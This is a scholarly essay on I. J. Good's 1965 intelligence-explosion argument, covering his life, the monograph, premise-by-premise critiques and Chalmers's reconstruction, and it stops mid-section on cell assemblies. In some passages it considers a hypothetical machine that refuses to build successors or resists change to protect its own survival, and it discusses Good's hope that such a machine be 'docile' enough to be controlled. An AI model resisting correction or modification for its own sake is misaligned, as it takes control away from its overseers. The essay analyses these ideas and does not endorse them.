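# I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion and what it assumes about designing machines

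## Good and the 1965 monograph

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in machine intelligence that begins once machines can design machines better than themselves. The phrase comes from the British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009), who published as I. J. Good. In his 1965 monograph *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good argued that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that its designs would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call much the same idea recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, which then do the same.

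### I. J. Good

Good trained as a pure mathematician and took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1941. In May of that year he reported to Bletchley Park, the centre of British wartime code-breaking. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, describes how he spent his first two years there working under Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher, and how he acquired from Turing the Bayesian approach to statistics that he kept for the rest of his life. A Bayesian treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Turing measured the weight of a piece of evidence E for a hypothesis H in units he named decibans:

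10 · log₁₀ [ P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) ]

The ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Taking the logarithm lets the code-breaker add up independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them, and ten decibans turn even odds into ten to one. Some twenty years later, Good used the logarithm of a ratio of this kind in the monograph to represent the meaning of a statement. That ratio compares how probable a given train of thought is in someone who has heard the statement with how probable it is in someone who has heard the statement denied.

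In 1943 Good moved to the mathematician Max Newman's section, which used Colossus, an early electronic computer, against German teleprinter messages. In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) recalled belonging to the small group that helped specify the second version of Colossus, while T. H. Flowers headed the engineers. Newman then hired him at Manchester University, where he lectured on mathematics and electronic computing from 1945 to 1948 and, according to *A conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), made a few suggestions for the university's computer project. He also stayed in touch with Turing about computers and statistics. Virginia Tech, which holds Good's papers, describes the two as working together during and after the war, and Turing read the 1946 draft of Good's first book on probability.

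Good spent most of the next two decades in government and defence work, much of it secret. He interrupted this for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 to consult for the computer company IBM, partly to evaluate the perceptron, an early learning machine inspired by nerve cells. When the monograph appeared, he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He moved to Virginia in 1967 and stayed there. By then he had some standing as an authority on thinking machines, and the Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, notes that the director Stanley Kubrick consulted him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

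### The text

The monograph began as talks that Good gave in October 1962, at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles, and in January 1963, at the artificial intelligence sessions of the winter meetings of the IEEE, the American engineers' institute. The January paper was titled "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence". He completed a first draft of the monograph in April 1963 and what he described as a slightly amended version in May 1964, so the argument is a year or two older than its usual date of 1965. The monograph appeared on pages 31 to 88 of *Advances in Computers*, volume 6. Citations give the year as 1965 or 1966; a three-page extract from Good that Virginia Tech reissued in 2005 carries the copyright date 1965.

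Very little of those 58 pages concerns an intelligence explosion. The often-quoted passage opens the second section, "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", which is about four pages long. The section on recall and information retrieval is eleven pages long, and the one on cell assemblies is twenty. In the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory, a cell assembly is a group of brain cells that come to act together as a unit. Good proposed a modified version of this theory. Other sections cover communication, what "meaning" means and why a brain would use meaning at all.

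Good's answer to that last question was that meaning serves economy. Suppose that a hundred different statements can express each proposition, and that the brain stored every statement separately. Linking two propositions would then take 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between statements, whereas a brain that stores meanings needs only one. Good admitted that the figure of a hundred was a pure guess, but the saving is large on any plausible figure. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine, which would be very expensive, would have to economise in the same way.

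The intelligence explosion is Good's reason for writing the monograph more than its subject. He writes in the first sentence that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, and in the second that designing one will require a better understanding of the brain, of thought, or of both. He spends nearly all the rest of the monograph trying to develop that understanding.

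### The famous passage

Good's argument takes three sentences. He first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of these activities, he reasons, such a machine could design still better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention" people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good adds that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

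Good's proviso that the machine be docile qualifies his claim about the last invention, not his claim about the explosion. On his account, a machine that was not docile could also set off an explosion, but docility determines whether people would still need to invent things afterwards. By "docile" he means willing to explain how people might control it, so they would depend on the machine's cooperation before they had any other hold over it. Good does not say in the passage how to secure that cooperation. When he restates the claim in his conclusions, he leaves out the proviso and says the machine will be the last invention people need make "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'".

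Despite this omission, the danger did trouble Good. C. F. Carter had estimated the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds, and a few paragraphs after the famous passage Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he remarks that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association for dealing with the dangers. Good seems to have grown more pessimistic towards the end of his life. According to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote in an unpublished statement of 1998 that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

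### Where the idea came from

In the passage about human intelligence falling behind, Good cites three of his own earlier pieces. The oldest is his 1951 review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) is the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. It already describes a machine designing a better machine and an "explosion" following, which shows that Good had the core of the argument more than six years before the monograph appeared. The last is an essay, "The social implications of artificial intelligence", in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of what Good called partly baked ideas, of which he was general editor.

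Other people had related ideas, including the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). In 1956 he published a paper called "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in the collection *Automata Studies*. He explained the idea behind the title in a textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He reasoned that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. Since people know how to amplify the power of selection, they should be able to amplify intellectual power, just as they amplify physical power. Good's argument goes further because the amplified intelligence takes over the work of amplifying.

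Good's references fall well short of showing that he got the idea from Ashby, though they make it quite likely that he had seen Ashby's 1956 paper. Both the 1959 lecture and the monograph cite Ashby's book *Design for a Brain*, but neither cites the paper. The monograph does cite Donald MacKay's chapter in *Automata Studies*, which directly follows Ashby's paper in that volume.

### The forecast

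Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though he described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions. He expected that by about 1980 the feats of people and computers working closely together would encourage large grants for further development.

Good had made a bolder forecast in the 1958 lecture, where he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1988. This estimate was conditional on such a brain being developed within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. A "really useful" brain may also be easier to build than an ultraintelligent one, so the two forecasts are not strictly comparable. In 1970 he still expected the ultraintelligent machine within a few decades.

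Good's forecast failed, since the century ended without any machine that came close to his definition. He had said only that such a machine was "more probable than not", so one miss does not refute his claim, though it does count against the judgement behind it. The miss does not affect the famous passage, which concerns what would follow if the machine existed, not when it would be built.

### Two questions about the argument

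Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural net, a network of simple connected units that loosely imitate nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, with some connections counting positively and others negatively, and typically sends its own signal when the total passes a threshold. The net learns by changing the strengths of its connections, so nobody has to write down its rules in advance.

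The architecture of a machine or program is the overall plan of its parts and how they connect. A computer with one processor that works through its instructions in order has a different architecture from a net in which millions of units are active at once. Doubling the number of units, or running them twice as fast, does not change the architecture.

Good's inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines depends on counting design among the "intellectual activities". He gives no argument for this, perhaps because he thought it needed none. But a designer may also have to build prototypes, run experiments, wait for the results, buy equipment and rely on the work of many other people. Surpassing everyone at thinking would not by itself give a machine the means to do these things. It is therefore an open question whether designing machines requires more than intellectual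 work and, if so, how much the other requirements would slow the explosion.

Good says a good deal about how the first ultraintelligent machine, which people would design, might work. He says almost nothing about the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, and asks instead "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This suggests that he expected new principles that the first machine did not use. But his argument requires only that the later machines be better, and a machine can be better than its predecessor by being faster, larger or cheaper on the same principles. The argument therefore leaves open which kind of improvement he expected.

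## The argument, premise by premise

Good's famous passage leaves out several things that the argument needs. The numbered steps below set out the argument, including one (step 3) that he did not write down.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. This is Good's definition.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. This is the design premise.
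3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at designing machines.
4. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
5. Therefore, once an ultraintelligent machine exists, there will be an intelligence explosion.

In step 4, Good writes "even better machines" without saying what they would be better than. They must be better than the machine that designs them, or the series would end with the first ultraintelligent machine.

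Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it has to reject the design premise, for example by arguing that designing machines takes more than thought. Good also says that human intelligence would be "left far behind", but that doesn't depend on an explosion, because a machine that far surpasses everybody has already left them far behind.

Steps 4 and 5 do not follow from the steps before them. They need tacit premises, meaning things that the argument requires but Good does not state. Step 4 needs two:

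- The first machine is a better designer than the whole group of people who made it, not just better than each of them.
- A machine better than the first one is possible.

Step 5 needs four more:

- A machine that is better overall is also better at designing machines, and the same goes for its successors.
- The gains from one machine to the next do not shrink too quickly.
- Each machine does not take too long to design and build.
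- Machines that could design better machines actually do so, and somebody builds what they design.

### How a machine could improve on itself

The best designer in the world usually cannot design something better than themselves. For example, an engineer who is better than everyone at designing bridges cannot design a better engineer. The first ultraintelligent machine is different because worse designers made it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that a machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than any that people can design. So if people designed this machine, it can design a better machine than itself.

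Write D(x) for the best machine that a designer x can design. Let M be the first machine and P the people who designed it. M cannot be better than the best machine that P can design, and if M is a better designer than P, then the best machine that M can design is better than the best that P can. In symbols:

D(M) > D(P) ≥ M

So M can design a machine better than itself. It only has to do what its makers did, but better, which requires no special insight into its own workings.

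"Better designer" must mean here that M's best design is better than people's, not that M reaches the same design sooner or more cheaply. If people had already designed the best possible machine, M could only equal it. Chalmers thinks human intelligence is probably nowhere near an upper limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one. This does not quite establish that a machine better than the first is possible, because the first would already be far above human intelligence and so nearer to any limit. But designers rarely find the best possible design the first time they succeed, and Good expected people to arrive at the machine's parameters, and even its "design philosophy", by successive approximation. A better machine than the first is therefore very likely to be possible.

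### One person or a team

The proof that M can improve on itself requires M to be a better designer than P. Good's definition does not guarantee this, because it compares the machine with "any man however clever", which means one person at a time, and P may be a large team. Good expected a large effort. He wrote that the machine would not be on the drawing board until many people had "talked big" and others had "built small", and he estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

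Suppose we rate machines on some scale of quality, and the best machine any one person could design alone rates 20. A team of thousands designs M, which rates 100. The best machine that M can design alone rates 80. M then far surpasses every person at designing machines, as the definition requires, but it cannot design a machine as good as itself. Nothing in Good's passage rules this case out, so step 4 does not follow from step 3.

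Later writers have also compared machines with groups. Prescott (2013) describes how culture and technology join individual brains into an "enhanced collective intelligence". He sees no obvious ceiling to it, since people can keep creating technologies that make them collectively smarter, and he considers the prospects for an explosion if future AI has to surpass this collective intelligence. Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's secret weapon*, discusses cumulative culture, in which people build on what others have already worked out. He argues that AIs would have a reason to value people's continued flourishing, because including people would make the group that deliberates more diverse.

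A machine could learn from the same libraries as its makers, so culture helps the team less than it may seem to. The team's advantage over the machine is that many people can work on different parts of the problem at once.

One way to repair the argument is to read "far surpass" as a margin so wide that the machine outdoes any team. Speed alone might provide this. Chalmers (2012), replying to his commentators, imagines a being that could achieve in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But Good doesn't quantify "far", and a machine with a much smaller lead would still meet his definition.

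Another way to repair the argument is to build many copies of the machine. If the team had a thousand members, a thousand machines should do better, since each is better than the person it replaces. This assumes that machines cooperate at least as well as people and that somebody can pay for a thousand of them. Good thought the price of even the first would be "exceedingly high".

The cheapest repair is to let M join the team that made it. As long as M adds something, the enlarged team can design a better machine than the original team could, and therefore a better machine than M:

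D(P + M) > D(P) ≥ M

This starts the series and requires only a useful machine, not an ultraintelligent one. But it weakens Good's other conclusion. People would still do part of the designing, so the first machine would not be the last invention they need to make. They could stop inventing only after the machines had improved enough to design without them.

### Why "better each time" is not enough

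Even if every machine in the series can design a better one, there may be no explosion, depending on how much better each machine is. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out that an AI system might improve itself an infinite number of times and never get beyond a fixed level. In his example, each generation improves by half as much as the last, so the system's intelligence never more than doubles.

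The table compares this case with two others. All of them start from a level of 100 and have a first gain of 50.

| Generation | Each gain is half the last | The gain is always 50 | The gain is always 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 175 | 200 | 225 |
| 3 | 187.5 | 250 | 337.5 |
| 5 | 196.9 | 350 | 759.4 |
| 10 | 199.9 | 600 | 5,767 |

Every machine in the table is better than the one before it, but only a gain of 50 per cent each time produces anything like an explosion. With halving gains the level never passes 200, and with a constant gain of 50 it rises in a straight line.

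The cases differ only in the ratio r of each gain to the previous one, which is 0.5 for the halving gains, 1 for the constant gains and 1.5 for the gains of 50 per cent. After n generations the level is:

100 + 50 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

When r is less than 1, the level can never pass 100 + 50/(1 − r). That limit is 200 when r is 0.5, 600 when r is 0.9, and 5,100 when r is 0.99. So a critic of Good needs to show more than that the gains shrink, because if they shrink slowly, the machines may still improve a great deal before they level off. Walsh's "doubling" also depends on the size of the first gain. Gains that halve each time add up to no more than twice the first one, so a first gain of 10 would give a limit of 120.

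The whole argument assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale, so that one machine might rate 100 and another 150. Walsh notes that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The same machines could therefore be exploding on one scale and improving steadily on another. A claim that there will be an explosion has a clear meaning only once someone says what is growing and why that measure matters, which Good does not do.

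### How long each generation takes

The table counts generations, not years. If each generation takes two years, ten generations take 20 years, and with gains of 50 per cent the level rises more than fifty-fold in that time. If each generation takes twice as long as the one before (2 years, then 4, then 8), the same ten generations take 2,046 years, which nobody would call an explosion. But if each takes half as long as the one before, the total is:

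2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ten generations then take slightly less than four years, and there is room for any number of others before the four years are up.

Chalmers calls the reasoning behind this last series the "speed explosion". He credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's short version from 1996. Suppose it takes designers two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling makes them work twice as fast. The next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next takes six months, and so on.

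Chalmers points out that a speed explosion can occur without an intelligence explosion. Walsh, adapting an idea from Vernor Vinge, remarks that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. But shorter generations can turn steady improvement into an explosion. If the generations get shorter in this way, even a constant gain of 50 per generation takes the machines past any given level within four years. If the gains halve with each generation, however, the machines still never pass 200.

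If the gain is 50 per cent and the generations get shorter, the level at the end of each generation is given by this formula, where t is the number of years since the start:

100 × [4/(4 − t)]^0.585

This is 150 after two years and 225 after three, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 4. Such growth is much faster than exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) says that the most common model of an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic growth, which behaves like this, and that it is hard to overstate how strong an assumption it is. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 implied that, if the trend continued, the population would become infinite by 2026. Instead growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that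 the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

No real process could get through infinitely many generations in four years, and Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop the series. He replies that machines might still far exceed human intelligence before then. The halving also assumes that all the work speeds up along with the computers, but a factory or an experiment may take as long as before.

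Exponential growth is not always fast. At 2 per cent a year, Thorstad calculates, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, whereas if it doubled every two years it would take 20. Good's passage gives neither the size of the gains nor the length of a generation, so it does not establish any of these kinds of growth.

### From "could" to "would"

In one sentence, Good goes from what the machine "could" design to what "would" then happen. But a machine that can design a better one may not do so. Good knew of this difficulty from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that this "would not be an insuperable difficulty", because the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

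This is a good answer to the machine in the story, which objects only to being out of work, but a weaker one in general. A machine that cares about its own survival might also not want to be changed beyond recognition, and one with no interest in better machines would have no reason to improve itself. The machine would also need new equipment, which its owners might refuse to pay for. Good has shown that one motive need not prevent an explosion, but "unquestionably" requires that nothing else will prevent it.

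Good put the argument differently in a 1958 lecture at IBM. Once a machine is "good enough", at a cost of say $100 million, people can put it to work designing an even better one. "At this point," he says, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur." In this version people decide what the machine works on, so what it would choose for itself matters less. Good adds that it will be important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

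The lecture also avoids the problem about teams. There, Good requires only that the machine be good enough, presumably at designing a better machine, rather than that it surpass every person. Step 4 is then true by definition, and the question becomes whether anybody can build such a machine. The monograph's version is more ambitious, because Good tries to derive the machine's ability to improve on itself from its superiority to people. The lecture's version is safer, but Good says no more in it about the size of the later gains than he does in the monograph.

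### The critical size

In the lecture, Good expected the change to be sudden because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little real use until it came close to what he called "the critical size". If he was right, the transition from having no very good machines to having "a great many exceedingly good ones" would be very short. He favoured work on simulating artificial intelligence on general-purpose computers because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

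The words "critical size" and "explosion" suggest an analogy with nuclear fission, though Good does not spell it out. In a lump of uranium below the critical size, each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and the reaction dies away. Above the critical size, each causes more than one on average, and the reaction grows exponentially. Similarly, the gains in the table die away if the ratio r is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

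But the analogy does not show that machine intelligence has a critical size, or that r would stay above 1 beyond that size. A short transition also requires that machines below the critical size are of little use. This has turned out to be wrong, because neural nets were useful for years before they could do much to design better ones. By 2016, according to Walsh, deep learning (the training of artificial neural nets with many layers) had dramatically improved speech recognition and computer vision, while people were still the ones improving the learning algorithms.

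The monograph makes a claim related to the idea of a critical size, though it does not mention one. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. If so, there would be little time between a machine as clever as an ordinary person and one far cleverer than anybody. Good gives no evidence for the figure, and it applies only to the step to the first ultraintelligent machine, not the steps after it.

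### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers made the most careful attempt to fill in what Good left out. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
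3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will exist before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It may involve circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources, or motivation, as when people decide to prevent the research or a machine does not want a successor.

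Good simply supposes that an ultraintelligent machine exists. Chalmers argues for the first premise by saying that people will be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too. His argument for the second premise relies on an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction is not obviously extendible, because better sex does not necessarily produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. But he expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, and he thinks simulated brains would help people find an extendible method.

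The third premise uses Good's argument. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He argues that each system in the series can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. This rules out the halving gains in the table, but it guarantees only linear growth, not exponential. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio instead. If each system is 1.5 times as intelligent as its creator, it takes 12 generations to reach a hundred times the starting level. If each is 1.1 times as intelligent, it takes 49. At two years per generation, that is 24 years or 98 years, so Chalmers needs a further assumption to get "soon after". He suggests that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

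The argument then depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This makes explicit two premises that Good left tacit, that better machines are better designers and that the gains do not shrink too quickly. Chalmers handles the move from "could" to "would" with the clause about defeaters, which limits the conclusion to cases where nothing interferes. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating still better systems might overcome them, but only if it came first, since otherwise other AI+ systems might be able to stop it.

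Chalmers's argument still has the problem about teams. He defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent person, as Good does, but he needs AI₁ to be more intelligent than its creator. If the creator is a team that can do more than AI₁ can, then δ is negative and the series does not start.

### Is the proportionality thesis true?

Chalmers allows that the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might produce only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, so that the total increase would never pass 22 per cent. He thinks it more likely that a 10 per cent increase would lead to breakthroughs, and so to an increase of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. Even among people, he says, relatively small differences in design capacity seem to make a large difference to what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer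 where an average person would have designed "nothing of importance".

Thorstad has two objections to this example. First, it comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about whether large gains would continue through many generations. Second, relying on it means confusing intelligence with the capacity to design. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers.

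Both objections seem right to the extent that one example cannot support a claim about a whole series. Good is partly protected from the second because his definition requires the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, including design, so he does not have to infer its skill at design from its general intelligence. But the definition does not imply that the machines it designs will be better designers in turn, and he needs something like the proportionality thesis to support that step. Walsh similarly distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. He notes that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

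Chalmers states a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. If people can create systems with more of some capacity G than they have themselves, and an increase in G always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G, then, absent defeaters, G will explode, and so will any capacity that rises with it. Programming ability might be an example of G. This version is useful against critics who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, among whom Thorstad counts the philosopher Jesse Prinz. It does not make the proportionality thesis any easier to establish, since G has to satisfy the same condition. It also leaves open which other capacities would explode along with G, though Chalmers thinks scientific ability is a likelier candidate than happiness.

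### The commentators and Chalmers's reply

A few of the twenty-six commentaries on Chalmers's article bear directly on these steps. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had excluded this by stipulating that every increase is at least δ. He had, but as he recognises, McDermott can accept the stipulation and still deny that there will always be another system that satisfies it. McDermott also said that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only for the small step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods.

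Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued that designing a system with more than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge. If he were right, people could not build the first such system until they had a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain without much theoretical understanding of it, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a different route from the brain's. Good had already noted in 1958 that it may be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

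The economist Robin Hanson thought that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because human intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and culture adds more. Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked how long this growth would take. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but not AI++. Hanson's objection does show that an "explosion" is interesting largely because of its speed, and Good says nothing definite about how fast it would be.

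Prinz's objections concern defeaters. He started from Nick Bostrom's argument that we are probably simulated, since there may be many more simulated beings than unsimulated ones. Prinz reasoned that if an intelligence explosion is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are simulating us. They would probably destroy us before we could produce AI++ and threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, collect the statistics at the end, and find ways to keep the simulated beings from getting out, so they would have little reason to fear us. Prinz also suggested that people might destroy themselves by more ordinary means, such as disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers accepted that this could happen, since he claims only that there will be an explosion absent defeaters.

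It is hard to give the argument about simulations much weight, because it depends on several guesses about what superintelligent beings would want. The ordinary catastrophes are a more serious problem for Good than for Chalmers. Most of them would prevent people from building the first machine, which Good only supposes to exist. But a war could also begin after people built the machine and before it designed anything, and Good's "unquestionably" doesn't allow for this.

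Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. The most pointed challenge to the thesis that he reports came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. Suppose we teach someone to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so this "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion".

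Hardly anybody would accept this conclusion, though the reasoning has the same form as Good's. The form alone therefore cannot justify Good's conclusion, and his defenders have to point to some difference between teaching and designing machines. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to produce a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not have pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the brain may make the returns diminish. The last looks like the most important difference, because a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, whereas the designer of a machine can give it more parts, faster parts or a different architecture.

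## The machine Good expected people to build first

Good expected the first machine to have three main parts: a very large artificial neural net, an ordinary electronic computer, and a large store of information with equipment for searching it. The net would do most of the thinking. It would use the computer for work that follows exact rules and the store for information it did not hold itself. Good wrote much more about how the machine would work than about how to build it. He offered no blueprint and declined to discuss transistors or diodes.

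Good had already settled on this division of labour in his 1958 lecture at IBM. He said there that designers can try to imitate the physiology of the brain, or they can analyse an intelligent activity, such as playing checkers or proving theorems in geometry, and write a program that does it. Most of the work until then had gone into writing programs. He guessed that an efficient machine would combine the two, with a general-purpose computer for the parts of thinking that people had analysed completely and partly random networks for the rest. It is hard to program a skill that nobody can put into words. People can recognise a man's face, for example, without being able to draw it.

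### Why so many parts would work at once

Good called a machine "ultraparallel" if a vast number of its parts work at the same time. He argued for such a machine by comparing the speed of computers with the size of the brain. He put the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at about five billion. Each has thousands of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, which would make them perhaps a million times as fast as the brain.

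A million is a large advantage, but five billion is a larger number. In the lecture, Good said that a neuron takes about a millisecond to recover after it fires, so it can fire at most about 1,000 times a second. The whole cortex could then manage at most:

5,000,000,000 × 1,000 = 5 × 10¹² firings a second

A computer that handles pulses one at a time, at a billion a second, is too slow by a factor of 5,000. If it also has to work out each pulse's effect at thousands of synapses, it is too slow by a factor of several million.

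Good's count of neurons was probably too low. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 16 billion for the cortex, and the three studies it compares found between about 7 and 32 billion in different people. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the usual figure for the whole brain, 86 billion, comes from four brains, and that the two available studies together allow an average anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. However, neurons usually fire much less often than they could. The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* assumes neurons fire a few tens of times a second and still arrives at about 10¹⁶ connections a second for the whole brain. A computer working one step at a time, at a billion steps a second, would be ten million times too slow, so Good's argument still holds.

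But the argument assumes that a machine must do as many operations as the brain, and Good doubted this. Neurons are not fully reliable, and some die during a person's lifetime. The brain must therefore do a good deal of extra work to guard against errors, and a machine made of reliable components could skip that work. He concluded that "it seems just possible that ultraparallel working will not be essential". He still assumed ultraparallel working, partly because a machine with only a few of its components active at any moment wastes the rest, and partly because of his views on memory.

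Good estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and the computers of his day could already store that many. The difficulty was finding the right one quickly. Neurons conduct signals too slowly for the brain to search its memories one by one, so he thought it must search them largely in parallel. He found further evidence in Zipf's law, which describes how often people use common and rare words. Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of the law requires the effort of recalling the rth most common word to grow roughly as the logarithm of r. The 10,000th most common word would then take about four times as much effort to recall as the tenth, whereas in a one-by-one search, where effort grows in proportion to r, it would take 1,000 times as much.

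Good illustrated parallel search with an imaginary library in which every document has its own tuned circuit. The customer's index terms go to all the circuits at once, much as someone asks a whole theatre whether there is a doctor in the house. The document whose circuit responds most strongly comes out first. If it does not satisfy the customer, the system disconnects that circuit and repeats the search. It might stop after ten documents, or once the probability that it has found the right one exceeds 95 per cent.

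### Connections by radio

A net of this size needs an enormous number of connections. If each word in a vocabulary of 30,000 had its own artificial neuron, and every pair of neurons were joined by a wire in each direction, the net would need 30,000 × 29,999 wires, or about 900 million. Good thought this would be very expensive, so he suggested giving many of the machine's elements a tiny radio transmitter and receiver instead.

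Two neighbouring artificial neurons would connect by radio when the transmitter of one and the receiver of the other were tuned to the same or nearly the same frequency. Closer tuning would make the connection stronger. Each receiver would have numerous filters for picking up different frequencies, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning of these filters, without being rewired. The radios' range would be small compared with the size of the machine. Good does not explain why, but a short range would presumably let distant parts of the machine use the same frequencies without interfering. He says only that radio "might be useful", and the rest of his design would work just as well with any connections whose strength can change.

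### Cell assemblies and subassemblies

Good also wanted to know what a thought would be in such a net. He started from Donald Hebb's theory in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* quotes Hebb's learning rule, which says that when one neuron repeatedly takes part in firing another, some change in one or both of them makes the first more effective at firing the second. Neurons that are often active together therefore come to form a cell assembly. They excite each other in closed loops, which keep the assembly active for a while after the stimulus ends. A train of thought is a series of assemblies, each setting off the next.

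Hebb's original theory included excitation but no inhibition. His student Peter Milner pointed out that without inhibition each assembly would spread until it filled the whole cortex, eventually leaving only one. According to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, Hebb later said that he "had been afraid to postulate" inhibition, which physiologists had not yet established. In Milner's 1957 revision, "The cell assembly: mark II", neurons inhibit their neighbours.

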